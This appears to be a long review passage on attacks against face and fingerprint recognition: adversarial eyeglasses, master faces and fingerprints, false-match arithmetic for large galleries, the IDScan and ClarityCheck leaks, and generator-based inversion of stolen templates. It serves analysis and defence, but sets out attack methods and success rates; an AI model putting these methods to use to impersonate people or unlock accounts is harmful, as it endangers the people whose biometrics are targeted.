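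A year later, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) examined how to impersonate a face rather than reconstruct one. It assumed an attacker who knows all the weights of a face recogniser but can control only their own appearance. The recognisers were built on a public 39-layer network trained on 2,622 celebrities, which the researchers adapted to recognise themselves as well. When they altered the attacker's picture directly, the network classified it as the chosen target every time, and the average change of 1.7 per pixel was probably too small for a person to notice.

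Such a change is too small to work in the physical world. Printing a pattern and scanning it again introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the change. Sharif and colleagues therefore made much larger changes but confined them to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. They also favoured patterns that tolerated small movements, had gradual colour transitions and used colours that a printer could reproduce. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames and tried to pass as randomly chosen people, with success rates between 16% and 100% depending on the wearer and the target. A stricter threshold reduced the success rate to zero for two of the six impersonations.

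The experiment used pictures taken in a room without outside windows, from a fixed distance, with the wearers keeping a neutral expression. The system also had to choose among only 10 or 143 people, while a phone checks a face against one template at a strict threshold. The experiment therefore showed that a calculated input can still work after being printed and photographed under favourable conditions, but it gives little indication of how likely the attack is to succeed against a phone.

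### What recent work has changed

The main change in reconstruction is that recent methods search the outputs of a generator, a network that produces realistic images, instead of all possible pixel patterns. According to Ho and colleagues, they first train the generator on public pictures similar to the private ones, then look for an output that the target network recognises. Almost everything such a generator produces looks like a face, whether or not it is the right one, whereas Kissner's results from 2019 looked mostly like noise.

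Work on worn objects has moved beyond glasses. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes patterned face masks, which became unremarkable during the COVID-19 pandemic, as well as glasses frames designed by a generator trained on pictures of real eyewear, so that they attract less attention. Other researchers simulate a three-dimensional face under different lighting and viewpoints while they compute the pattern, to prepare it for conditions that Sharif and colleagues had to avoid. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces three such lines of work, sorted by the physical medium the attacker uses.

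*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reviews two further methods, a 3D-printed patterned piece worn on the face and a projector that casts a light pattern onto the face. The printed piece transfers better to networks whose weights the attacker does not know and can evade some checks for fakes, but it requires specialised printing and a precise fit to the wearer's face. *Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that recent physical attacks, though more robust, often still need fabrication, equipment or separate calculations for each person.

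Many of these studies concern dodging, in which a person tries not to be recognised, often to protect their privacy. Dodging is easier than impersonation because any wrong answer counts as success. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), for example, uses patterns displayed on a smartphone screen to keep real cameras from recognising someone. A high success rate in dodging is not evidence that the same technique would let anyone log in as another user.

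### What stands between a computed input and a login

An attacker needs a target to imitate. The networks that Fredrikson and Sharif attacked had an output for each person, so their weights already contained that information. The same is true when each user has a separate classifier. An attacker who steals the 28 numbers of a linear touch classifier has both the direction to search in and the decision boundary to cross. With the weights of a shared extractor, an attacker can work out how to move an embedding in any direction, but not which direction leads to a particular customer's template.

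Developers usually train a face network with a final layer that has one output per training identity, then remove that layer before release. Earlier inversion methods depended on those outputs. *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) recovers faces of people in the training data without those outputs or a target, using a generator and a test of whether an image resembles something the network was trained on. This threatens those people's privacy, but they may not be customers of the system that uses the network.

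For faces, however, the missing target is a modest obstacle, because anyone with the extractor can run it on a photograph of the customer, and the resulting embedding should lie close to the stored template. The obstacle is greater for traits that few people make public, such as the way they swipe across a screen.

The face detector that hinders random images also stops the crudest computed inputs, and Kissner notes that most iris scanners have a similar check. Such checks do little against images from a generator that produces only faces, or against slightly altered real photographs like those in the digital tests of Sharif and colleagues, because both kinds of image contain a face.

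An input that has to pass through the system's own camera loses some detail. *From Pixels to Reality* lists changes in lighting, sensor noise, optics, autofocus and the product's own image processing as reasons why results from purely digital tests may not carry over to real cameras. It also notes that researchers rarely test against commercial cameras whose software they can't inspect. An attacker who injects data behind the sensor avoids most of these losses, so how much the camera hinders an attack depends on how well the system protects the path from the camera to the network.

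*Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (2025) presents a liveness test, which checks for signs of a living person. The test examines the background as well as the face, because the paper or display showing a fake face is usually visible in the image. It takes at most one or two seconds on an ordinary processor. Such a test addresses the easiest way to use a reconstructed face, holding up a print of it. Sharif and colleagues made the same point about the faces recovered in 2015, and chose glasses partly because the wearer is alive and looks ordinary.

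Many liveness tests are also trained networks. An attacker who has their weights as well as the recogniser's can search for a single input that passes both checks, so the checks are less independent than they appear. Keeping only the recogniser's weights secret would then protect a system less than using a liveness test that also relies on evidence a flat image cannot supply, such as Face ID's depth map.

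Kilany and Mahfouz say that white-box attacks may also fail because the developer may have included such inputs in the training data to teach the network to resist them. They add that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training did not cover.

### Reading the weights and altering them

The attacks described so far only require the attacker to read the model file, for example by copying it from a phone they have bought. An attacker who can change the file that the target system itself loads can alter the network to accept a chosen input, so they no longer need to search for one that it already accepts. Kissner describes two versions of this attack. In one, the altered network accepts everybody, which its owner would soon notice. In the other, it behaves normally except on one input that the attacker has chosen. Tests on ordinary samples are unlikely to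 reveal this second change, because no test set covers every possible input. Kissner warns that companies sometimes store model files apart from their program code and protect them less carefully, and advises them to guard a model file like a database of passwords.

Integrity checks can detect that a network has been altered without determining what the change does. The developer computes a hash of the finished file and signs it with a private key. Before loading the network, the device recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the device can refuse the file even if the altered network would perform well in tests. This protection fails if the attacker can also replace the checking program or the key it relies on, and it does not cover tampering before the developer signs the file or after the device loads it into memory. It also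 does not prevent reading, because an attacker can copy the file unchanged and run the network on their own computer.

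## Inputs that match many enrolled people

The attacks described so far aim at one chosen person. An untargeted attack succeeds if it opens any enrolled account, so the attacker looks for inputs that match as many people as possible. The attacker needs neither a photograph of a victim nor a stolen template.

### What chance alone gives an impostor

An untargeted attack matters only if it does better than luck. Suppose an impostor has Q attempts on one account and presents a different stranger's face each time. As long as the false match rate (FMR) is small, the chance of getting in is about

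Q × FMR.

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, five attempts give a chance of 0.05%, and thirty give 0.3%.

Now suppose the system compares a single input with N enrolled people, as a door that recognises staff without asking for a name would. The input misses any one person with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one match is

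1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the chance that an input falsely matches at least one enrolled person is 1% for a gallery (the set of people a system searches) of 100, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. An FMR that is adequate for a phone with one owner can therefore be too high for a large gallery.

In *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025) estimate that the median number of inputs an attacker needs against a gallery of N people is about 0.69 / (N × FMR), where FMR is the false match rate. At an FMR of one in a million, that is about 690 inputs for 1,000 people. For 10 people the formula gives about 69,000, although the paper's text gives a figure near 1,000. Login systems that ask for a user name slow the attacker down, because the attacker has to submit each input separately under every name. Durbet and colleagues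 compare this to password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts to avoid locking any of them.

They also calculated how many people can enroll before two of them are likely to match by accident. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, so at an FMR of one in a million, the chance of at least one accidental match passes 50% at about 1,180 people. (The paper gives about a hundred, which fits an FMR of one in 10,000.) Either person in a matching pair could then open the other's account without computing an input.

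### Why independence matters

The formula for N people assumes that matching one person does not change the chance of matching another. Durbet and colleagues also showed that, without this assumption, the chance of some match lies between FMR and N × FMR. For 1,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, that range is 0.01% to 10%. The formula's estimate of 9.5% is close to the top of the range, so it is cautious for an impostor with an ordinary face.

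Treating comparisons as independent underestimates the risk from an attacker who can choose the face. Suppose 1% of the population look so alike to the extractor that they all match one another, and no other two people match. The FMR is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A random stranger matches someone in a gallery of 10,000 people only by belonging to this cluster, so the chance is about 1%, compared with 63% if comparisons were independent. But an attacker who presents a face from the cluster is almost certain to match somebody in the gallery, and has a 1% chance of matching a given account, a hundred times the FMR.

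The FMR is an average over pairs of people, so it does not show how the matches are distributed. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) accounts for part of this variation by giving each enrolled person a separate FMR. Durbet and colleagues assume that the attacker does not learn from failed attempts, and they leave attacks tailored to a particular system to case studies. Research on master fingerprints and master faces provides such case studies.

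### Master fingerprints

The fingerprint sensor on a phone is often too small to capture a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. A partial print is less distinctive than a full one, and each additional stored print increases the chance that a stranger's finger will match. Roy, Memon and Ross exploited this weakness to create "MasterPrints", which match many people. Their synthetic versions were only templates, lists of the points where ridges end or split, and could not be shown to a sensor.

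In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images by training a generator on real fingerprints, then searching its outputs for the image that a commercial matcher accepted for the most people. They had 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, and used half of the people for the search and the other half for testing.

| FMR per comparison | Ordinary print, any of 12 | Earlier synthetic template | New image, people in the search | New image, other people |
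|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | up to 12% | 33.4% | 89.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | up to 1.2% | 6.6% | 29.4% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | up to 0.12% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

The publicity used the middle row, where the FMR is 0.1%. *Fingerprint Authentication Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable, New Study Shows*, published by the Association of American Universities, reported a fake that could fool a system for "up to one in five people". Bontrager and colleagues consider an FMR of 0.1% realistic and doubt that any product uses 1%. Since the FMR applies to each comparison and a person has 12 stored prints, an ordinary print would match up to 1.2% of people by chance. The computed image therefore did about 19 times better than chance. Comparing its result with the 0.1% FMR for a single comparison would wrongly give 225 times.

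At the strictest setting it matched 4 of 360 people, fewer than the earlier template did. Even that setting is looser than a current phone's. Over 12 comparisons, it allows a false match for up to 1 person in 830, while Apple gives a rate of less than 1 in 50,000 for one finger with Touch ID. The researchers did not test real devices, so the experiment does not show that one fake finger would open a fifth of phones.

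The image also matched far fewer people on matchers that the search had not used. At 0.1% it matched 2.8% of people on an open-source matcher from NIST and 3.6% on a second commercial matcher, two to three times the chance level. A second image, based on inked fingerprints, matched 23% on the NIST matcher but only 0.8% on the commercial one.

An attacker with several attempts would want prints that match different people. Together, five of the earlier templates matched 30.7% of people at 0.1%, and *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) proposes ways to build such sets from complete images.

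### Master faces

A face camera captures the whole face, so master faces need another explanation. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues attribute them to crowded areas in the embedding space, where one face can match many of its neighbours. The same group produced the first such images in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). The title refers to "wolf samples", the general term for inputs that match many users. The faces generally still matched when printed or shown on a screen, but the systems had no check for fakes.

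The best-known result is in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021). Nine generated faces together matched 44% to 64% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs. Two of the three face networks used a match threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 1,000, at which nine ordinary faces would together match about 0.9% of people. The third used its developer's recommended threshold.

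Shmelkin and colleagues searched for the nine faces on the same people they then counted, which favours the attack. In a fairer test, they searched for one face using 4,038 people and measured it on 1,711 others, and it still matched 17% to 22% of them. Many of the faces looked elderly. The researchers suggest that older white men, a large group in the collection, vary less than younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

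They also found nine points in one network's embedding space that lay close enough to match 92% of the people. When they turned those points into pictures, no picture matched more than about 2%. An attacker who can submit embeddings directly could therefore match far more people than one who has to present a face.

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) extended the search to newer networks, where nine faces covered 6% to 60% of people. For systems that recognise the three-dimensional shape of a face, the paper reports 40% to 50% coverage, but at the loose equal error rate threshold.

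Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the images published by both groups on six networks from 2019 to 2021. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, with similarity scores like those between ordinary strangers. They concluded that the earlier successes depended on searching for master faces with the same network used to test them.

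This result shows that the published faces do not transfer, though Shmelkin and colleagues had not claimed that they would. It leaves open what a new search against a newer network would find. Terhörst and colleagues used geometry to address that question, calculating what share of people a perfect master face could match if the network separated everyone perfectly. The share is 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. Extrapolating from at most ten dimensions, they estimated that it is negligible in hundreds. However, the attack depends on crowded areas, which perfect separation rules out, so the calculation does not describe the networks in use.

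### The 2026 re-evaluation

Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, ran such a search against modern networks. Their attacker has 5, 10 or 30 login attempts, sees only whether each one is accepted, and does not know the weights, the threshold or anything about the victim. But the attacker knows which commercial face-comparison service the login system uses. Companies often disclose this, and anyone can buy access to the service.

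A buyer can get similarity scores for pictures they choose, but not for the enrolled customers. From these scores, the researchers worked out how the service arranges faces relative to one another. They then chose the group of positions that covered the most people in a public set of 93,431 and generated a face for each position. The fees for Amazon's service came to about $100.

The master faces were tested on Amazon's service and three open networks. The table shows results for 10,572 people from another public collection. Each cell gives the share of accounts opened with ordinary strangers' faces, then the share opened with master faces.

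| FMR | Attempts | Open network (ElasticFace) | Amazon's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.51% / 2.94% | 0.56% / 1.76% |
| | 10 | 1.03% / 5.21% | 1.11% / 3.10% |
| | 30 | 3.04% / 12.52% | 3.29% / 7.44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.055% / 0.445% | 0.055% / 0.158% |
| | 10 | 0.111% / 0.788% | 0.111% / 0.328% |
| | 30 | 0.331% / 2.197% | 0.332% / 1.039% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.010% / 0.040% | 0.008% / 0.014% |
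| | 10 | 0.021% / 0.112% | 0.015% / 0.051% |
| | 30 | 0.062% / 0.285% | 0.045% / 0.153% |

The ordinary faces did about as well as Q × FMR predicts, and the master faces did better in every row. Their advantage ranged from 1.6 to 9.5 times across all the networks and both test collections. The largest factor comes from LFW at the strictest setting, where the attack opened 0.076% of accounts. That is at most ten pictures, too few to make the exact factor reliable.

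The attack does better than ordinary strangers, but by much less than the 2021 figures suggested. With five attempts at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, it opened about one account in 630 on Amazon's service, compared with one in 1,800 for ordinary strangers.

Paik and Hwang also made master faces on an open network, without querying Amazon's service, and then submitted them to it. On the larger collection, with five attempts at 1 in 10,000, these faces opened 0.189% of accounts, slightly more than the tailored faces did. With thirty attempts they opened 0.568%, about half as many as the tailored faces. On LFW, five of them did no better than ordinary faces. Master faces can therefore sometimes transfer between modern networks, contrary to what the 2022 tests suggested, but an attacker could not count on it.

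The faces tailored to Amazon's service look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other ethnic groups. A guard watching the camera might notice the mismatch.

Paik and Hwang used digital images and did not attack any live login system, so their figures don't account for the camera or any check for fakes. They suggest that a service could add random noise to its scores to make the layout harder to recover, but they did not test this.

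### What makes a system more exposed

A small advantage in matching each enrolled person can become a large one when the gallery is large. If a set of master faces matches a share ρ of the population, the chance that it matches at least one of N enrolled people is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. This formula assumes that matches are independent, which is reasonable because the faces are fixed and the enrolled people are separate draws from the population. Using the five-attempt figures for Amazon's service at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a gallery of 1,000 people would admit an attacker 79% of the time with master faces and 42% of the time with ordinary faces. The rate for ordinary faces shows that a gallery of this size is too large for that threshold even without a computed attack.

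Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cut the ten-attempt success rate on Amazon's service from 3.1% to 0.05%. On pairs from LFW, the service rejected about 0.3% of genuine matches at both settings, but on a benchmark built around age differences, rejections rose from 2.9% to 6.3%.

A system can meet a strict overall FMR and still have a crowded area, because a small group whose members often match one another barely changes the average. NIST's rule that the FMR must hold for every demographic group helps find some of these cases, but the people a network confuses need not share a demographic label. Developers could look for crowded areas by searching for master faces on their own systems. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest using these faces to protect a system against dictionary attacks and reduce false matches.

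For fingerprints, doubling the number of stored prints per finger roughly doubles a stranger's chance of matching, unless the threshold rises to compensate. A larger sensor addresses the cause of the problem because each print contains more of the finger. Ross, one of the *DeepMasterPrints* researchers, argues in the AAU article that manufacturers who shrink their sensors need to raise the resolution significantly to capture additional detail.

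## What leaked biometric databases give an attacker

An attacker with a stolen biometric database can choose which person to impersonate, while a master face only works on whoever it happens to match. How useful the database is depends on what the operator stored, which may include a picture that unlocks the victim's account.

### Photographs, templates and models

A breach can expose raw samples, such as photographs and scans of identity documents. It can also expose templates, which in most modern face systems are embeddings, or the model files that produce and compare the templates.

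Photographs are the easiest leaked data to misuse. Every face recogniser takes pictures as input, so a good photograph of a customer may work against any of them, even if the attacker doesn't know which network the system runs. An attacker who can inject data behind the camera can submit the photograph without any further computation. A scanned driving licence also supplies a name, an address and a date of birth, which help the attacker claim the right account.

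A template on its own is less useful to an attacker, who can't present a list of numbers to a camera. The attacker could still submit it directly to a server that accepts embeddings from phones. An attacker with two companies' databases could also link their records. If both companies use the same extractor, one person's embeddings in the two databases lie close together, which shows that the companies share a customer even if neither database contains a name or a face.

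Neither use works across different extractors. Training and matching depend only on how embeddings lie relative to one another, and rotating the whole space leaves every angle between them unchanged:

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

for any rotation R. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one orientation over another, and two networks trained separately usually end up with different coordinates. To the second network, a template from the first looks much like a random vector, and random vectors almost never match in 512 dimensions.

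A leaked extractor alone doesn't give the attacker any customer's template to target. The table shows what each leak allows and what changes when the attacker also has the system's extractor.

| Leaked | Alone | With the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, document scans | A picture to show or inject; material for forged documents | An embedding for each person, close to their stored template |
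| Templates | Direct login where a server accepts embeddings; links between databases | A reconstructed face for each enrolled person |
| Weights of a per-user classifier | The direction to search in and the border to cross | A picture or recording that passes the whole system |
| Shared extractor | A way to search, but no target | |

The extractor is often the easiest item to get, because many systems start from a public network and some companies sell access to theirs.

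### What recent breaches exposed

*FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reported on 1 September that a dark-web shop called Nexus was selling scans of identity documents on more than 170 million people in North America. The shop listed over 153 million driving licences, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards. Krebs ran a blank search, which returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, so the total was credible. He also searched for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine, all of whom had travelled on or close to the date stamped on their scan.

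The trail led to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, marijuana dispensaries and other businesses. The company confirmed that an intruder had access to part of its cloud from early April to 2 September. It estimated in a filing with the Illinois attorney general that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*).

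This estimate fits the 153 million licence records only if each person appears ten to twelve times on average. Repeat visits to the same businesses could explain some of the repetition. But IDScan did not say how it reached its figure and had not seen all the stolen data, so the number of victims remains uncertain.

*IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a notice from IDScan that lists names and document numbers among the exposed data. The records on sale held more than this. Krebs's own record had six images, showing the front and back of his licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Document readers use infrared and ultraviolet light to check hidden security features, and experts warned that forgers could use such a set of images to make licences that pass automated checks. Not every record included a photograph,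 but one expert quoted by Whittaker said the collection was probably the largest database of facial images ever breached.

Krebs's licence scan dated from June 2025, so by IDScan's own account it had been in the cloud for about ten months before the intruder arrived. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, found that the company keeps all records of new customers by default, and that businesses on its cheapest plan cannot change this. The industry analyst Craig Keefner told him that the whole sector archives scans, although businesses need them only for a yes-or-no decision. Keefner's organisation found that ten of the 26 vendors it examined in September published nothing about how long they keep images. In November, six members of Congress urged IDScan and other identity firms to collect and keep less data, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn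 ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*.

The ClarityCheck exposure, two weeks before the IDScan news, involved no known theft. ClarityCheck lets people look up a phone number, an email address or a picture. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found its database open online, with 9,042,977 images of adults, teenagers and children in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles". TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* describes profile pictures, screenshots and scanned photographs, so despite the headline, these too were raw images, not templates. The company closed the database quickly, and nobody has found copies for sale, but ClarityCheck can't tell how long it was open or who accessed it without a deeper investigation.

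Older breaches exposed other biometric data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that intruders had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change their fingerprints as they could a stolen password. In 2019, researchers found an exposed database belonging to BioStar 2, a system that controls access to buildings. In *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations*, Tangari, Keskar and colleagues (2023) cite it as a leak of 23 gigabytes of biometric data and a reason to ask what a thief could do with templates.

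### How a generator turns a template into a face

Template inversion produces a face image from a stored embedding. The attacker collects public photographs of other people and runs each through the extractor, which gives a large set of faces paired with their embeddings. They then train a second network, a generator, in the opposite direction, so that it takes an embedding and returns a face. For a template t, an extractor E and a generator G, the aim is

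E(G(t)) ≈ t.

The extractor should map the new picture to the stolen template's position in the embedding space. The generator has never processed a picture of the victim, but it has learned how positions in that space correspond to faces in general, and it applies this to the template's position.

Many images can match the same template because an extractor discards most of its input. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and its embedding has 512. The generator is therefore also trained to match the pixels and textures of the original photographs, which makes its images more likely to look like the person. Many recent methods start from StyleGAN3, a network that already produces realistic faces, and train only a smaller network to convert a template into StyleGAN3's input.

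The method works because a small change to a face moves its embedding only slightly, which is also what makes embeddings useful for recognition. At every step, the training process can measure whether the picture is getting closer to matching the leaked embedding, which it couldn't do with a password hash.

Inverting a whole database takes little more computation than inverting one template, because nearly all the work goes into training. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that older methods searched separately for each victim and needed hundreds of passes through the generator per image, while its own method needs one.

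### Early results: inversion from a single template

Early attacks needed a great deal of training data. *Privacy Attacks Against Biometric Models with Fewer Samples* (2022) reduced this by combining the outputs of several models. Its attack used a thousandth of the face images needed by a 2019 attack and a tenth of the iris images needed by a 2020 attack. It required only the target network's embeddings, not its weights. Limiting how many embeddings a service returns therefore protects it less against this attack than against the earlier ones.

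Tangari and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot query the target system. The attacker has one stolen embedding and knows only that it came from a face or a fingerprint. They assumed that the system's developer had started from a public network, and they trained a classifier to identify that network from the embedding alone. Among 39 candidate networks, the classifier identified the right one for 97.6% of embeddings, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

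The attacker then trains a generator for the identified network. The researchers did this for five face and five fingerprint networks and compared the reconstructions with genuine samples, at a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. The highest success rate was 92%, for a face network called SENet50, when the attacker's training data included other pictures of the same people. Without such pictures the rate was 88%, but it fell to 41% when the attacker had also cropped and aligned the training faces differently from the system.

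The choice of network mattered as much as the attacker's data. Under the same favourable conditions, only 18% of reconstructions from FaceNet templates passed, although they were the closest to the original pictures by the paper's image measures. Resembling the victim is therefore not enough to pass, and the reconstructions that Ho and colleagues examined could pass without resembling anyone. For fingerprints, 59% to 73% of reconstructions passed under the favourable conditions, and 15% to 25% passed when the images had been prepared differently.

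An attacker who steals several templates of one person is considerably more likely to succeed. In one of the harder set-ups, which compared reconstructions with a different photograph of the victim, the success rate rose from 17% with one template to 38% with five, counting a success if any of the five reconstructions passed. Storing several templates per user, as phones do for fingerprints, therefore gives a thief more chances to pass.

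The attack became much weaker when the system's developer trained a public network further on 55,000 to 60,000 additional images. Its success rate fell from 38% to 7% for faces and from 72% to 10% for fingerprints, because the attacker had learned to invert the public version and the adapted one represented the same people differently. An attacker who can query the adapted network can avoid this problem by collecting training pairs from it directly.

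### Results from 2025 and 2026

In later papers, the attacker can make such queries, which is realistic for a system that uses a commercial service. Dai and colleagues trained a generator on a public collection of 70,000 faces. Their method predicts a description of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template, then gives the generator both the description and the template. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) instead uses separate generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to combine the parts into a face.

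Both papers compare each reconstruction with the photograph used to make the stolen template, to test whether it would pass if the system still uses that template. They also compare it with another photograph of the same person, to test whether it would pass if the victim has enrolled again or has an account with a different company. The table gives the share of reconstructions that passed.

| Study | Attacker's access to the network that made the template | FMR | Same photograph | Another photograph |
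|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangari and colleagues | No queries, but owns a copy of the public network | 1% | 10–92% | 5–89% |
| Tangari and colleagues | No queries and no copy | 1% | 3–25% | 3–16% |
| Dai and colleagues | Queries | 0.1% | 99% | 82% |
| Shen and colleagues, *LBFTI* | Queries | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |

The ranges for Tangari and colleagues cover different networks and training data. The other two rows use templates from ArcFace, a widely used public face network, and photographs from the LFW collection. The threshold in those two rows is ten times stricter than the one in the 2023 tests, but ten times looser than NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000.

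With the description of facial parts, 82% of Dai and colleagues' reconstructions matched another photograph of the victim, compared with 47% without it. Reproducing only the stolen template tends to copy the quirks of one photograph, whereas recovering the shape of the facial features produces a face that also matches other photographs.

*LBFTI* may assume a stronger attacker than it states. Its threat model lets the attacker query the network but not see its weights. However, training compares the template of each reconstructed face with the original template, and the results list ArcFace as the network used for this comparison. Learning from such a comparison normally requires back-propagation through the network, which requires its weights. Dai and colleagues avoided this by using a different network, ElasticFace, for the comparison. Whether the attack needs the weights hardly matters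 for a system built on a public network, since anyone can download them.

LFW is also an easy test. The *LBFTI* success rate against another photograph was 95% on LFW but 33% on AgeDB, a collection of 568 people photographed at very different ages. Part of the drop occurs because genuine photographs taken decades apart also match less reliably. The LFW figure is more relevant when the template was stolen recently and the customer enrolled recently.

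The reconstructions can also look convincing to people. In a survey, 85% of participants judged the *LBFTI* faces more similar to the originals than those from three earlier methods. The survey only compares the methods, so it doesn't show that a guard or bank clerk would accept a reconstructed face as the customer's.

### Templates from an unknown extractor

Each of these generators learns to invert one particular extractor, but a thief who finds a file of templates may not know which network produced it. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave four earlier generators, all trained on ArcFace, templates from other networks. At an FMR of 1%, about 1% of the resulting faces passed, the rate expected for strangers' faces.

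Their own system combines five translators, each trained on templates from a different extractor. Each extractor represents a family of networks whose embeddings form a similar overall shape. For instance, some networks give every embedding the same length, while others give longer embeddings to clearer pictures. A classifier estimates which family a stolen template belongs to and weights the translators accordingly.

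The researchers tested it on seven extractors not used in training. For the six whose templates the earlier generators could also process, 25% to 37% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph at an FMR of 0.1%, and 15% to 17% matched another photograph of the same person. These rates are low compared with those for a known extractor, but more than a hundred times what chance would produce. The broader training also reduced performance on ArcFace templates, where 57% of reconstructions matched another photograph, compared with 63% to 98% for the specialised generators.

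The result is surprising because knowing the family shouldn't be enough. A family describes the shape of the cloud of embeddings but not which direction corresponds to which face, so two networks of the same family can have clouds with the same shape and different orientations. Each of the five translators also failed on the unfamiliar networks when used alone, with a success rate of about 1%, as expected by chance. The networks may share more of their coordinates than the argument about rotations suggests, for example if developers started from the same weights. The tests by Tangari and colleagues also suggest this, since between 3% and 25% of their faces passed at a false match rate (FMR) of 1% even without a copy of the right network.

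A test by another group would help show how far to trust these numbers. A group based mainly at Jinan University in Guangzhou wrote all three papers from 2025 and 2026, which have three authors in common. The basic finding doesn't depend on them, though. When Dai and colleagues tested an earlier method by two other researchers, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 95% of its reconstructions matched the same photograph at an FMR of 0.1%.

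### Why a new model does not restore a leaked face

After a breach, an operator can replace its extractor and enrol everyone again. The stolen templates then cannot be submitted directly or matched to records in the new database. Replacing the extractor does not protect against stolen photographs, because any extractor that recognises the customer will also recognise those photographs.

Reconstructed faces are pictures too, so they can still work after the recognition model changes. Several of the papers tested this by submitting faces to recognition models that had not been used to make them. Shen, Gan and Xia made faces from ArcFace templates and submitted them to ElasticFace, which they had not used in training. At an FMR of 0.1%, 99% passed against the photograph the template came from and 94% against another photograph of the same person, almost as many as on ArcFace. On AgeDB, 25% passed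 against another photograph, compared with 33% on ArcFace.

However, the versions of ArcFace and ElasticFace in this test had the same internal structure and differed mainly in their training objective. When Dai and colleagues tried three networks with other structures, their faces did much worse, even against the same photograph.

| Recognition model | LFW | CelebA-HQ | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
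| HRNet | 65% | 59% | 10% |
| AttentionNet | 44% | 23% | 2% |
| GhostNet | 28% | 23% | 1% |

CelebA-HQ is a collection of high-quality celebrity pictures. The false match rate (FMR) is again 0.1%, and even the lowest figure is about ten times chance. All the networks in this comparison were trained on the same set of celebrity photographs, so a network trained on different data might resist better.

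Switching to a very different extractor thus removes part of the danger from stolen templates, while switching to a similar one removes very little. The old templates remain a risk as long as anyone has a copy of the old extractor, and an operator can't recall a public network. An operator can protect customers against the next theft by storing templates encrypted or transformed with a key, since it can replace the key.

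### The claim that templates cannot be reversed

Companies have often described templates as irreversible. Tangari and colleagues quote a 2017 Apple support page about Touch ID: "It isn't possible for someone to reverse engineer your actual fingerprint image". They also quote Microsoft as saying of Windows Hello, its computer login system, that stolen biometric data "cannot be converted back into a raw biometric sample" that the sensor would recognise.

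An attacker doesn't need the original picture, only one that the matcher accepts. For standard face networks, the experiments show that attackers with access to the extractor can produce such pictures for most templates. Apple's sentence is defensible if it refers to the exact picture, since an embedding of 512 numbers cannot preserve every pixel, and no method recovers the background or the lighting with certainty. But storing a face as a "mathematical representation" offers no protection by itself, because the embeddings in these experiments are mathematical representations too.

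The experiments don't refute the claims about Apple's and Microsoft's products, because the researchers tested neither company's templates. A thief would first have to get a Face ID template out of the Secure Enclave and then find a way to run Apple's extractor. Face ID also compares depth and an infrared image, so an ordinary colour picture would not be enough. Microsoft's claim is about the sensor, while the researchers submitted their images digitally. Their results apply most directly to systems that accept uploaded photographs or fail to protect the data path behind the camera.

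None of the inversion papers describes a criminal logging in with a face rebuilt from a stolen template. They cite leaks such as BioStar 2 as motivation and measure success on test databases. The IDScan thieves did not need inversion because the stolen data already included pictures. A login with a rebuilt face would be hard to detect afterwards because the system would record an ordinary match, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

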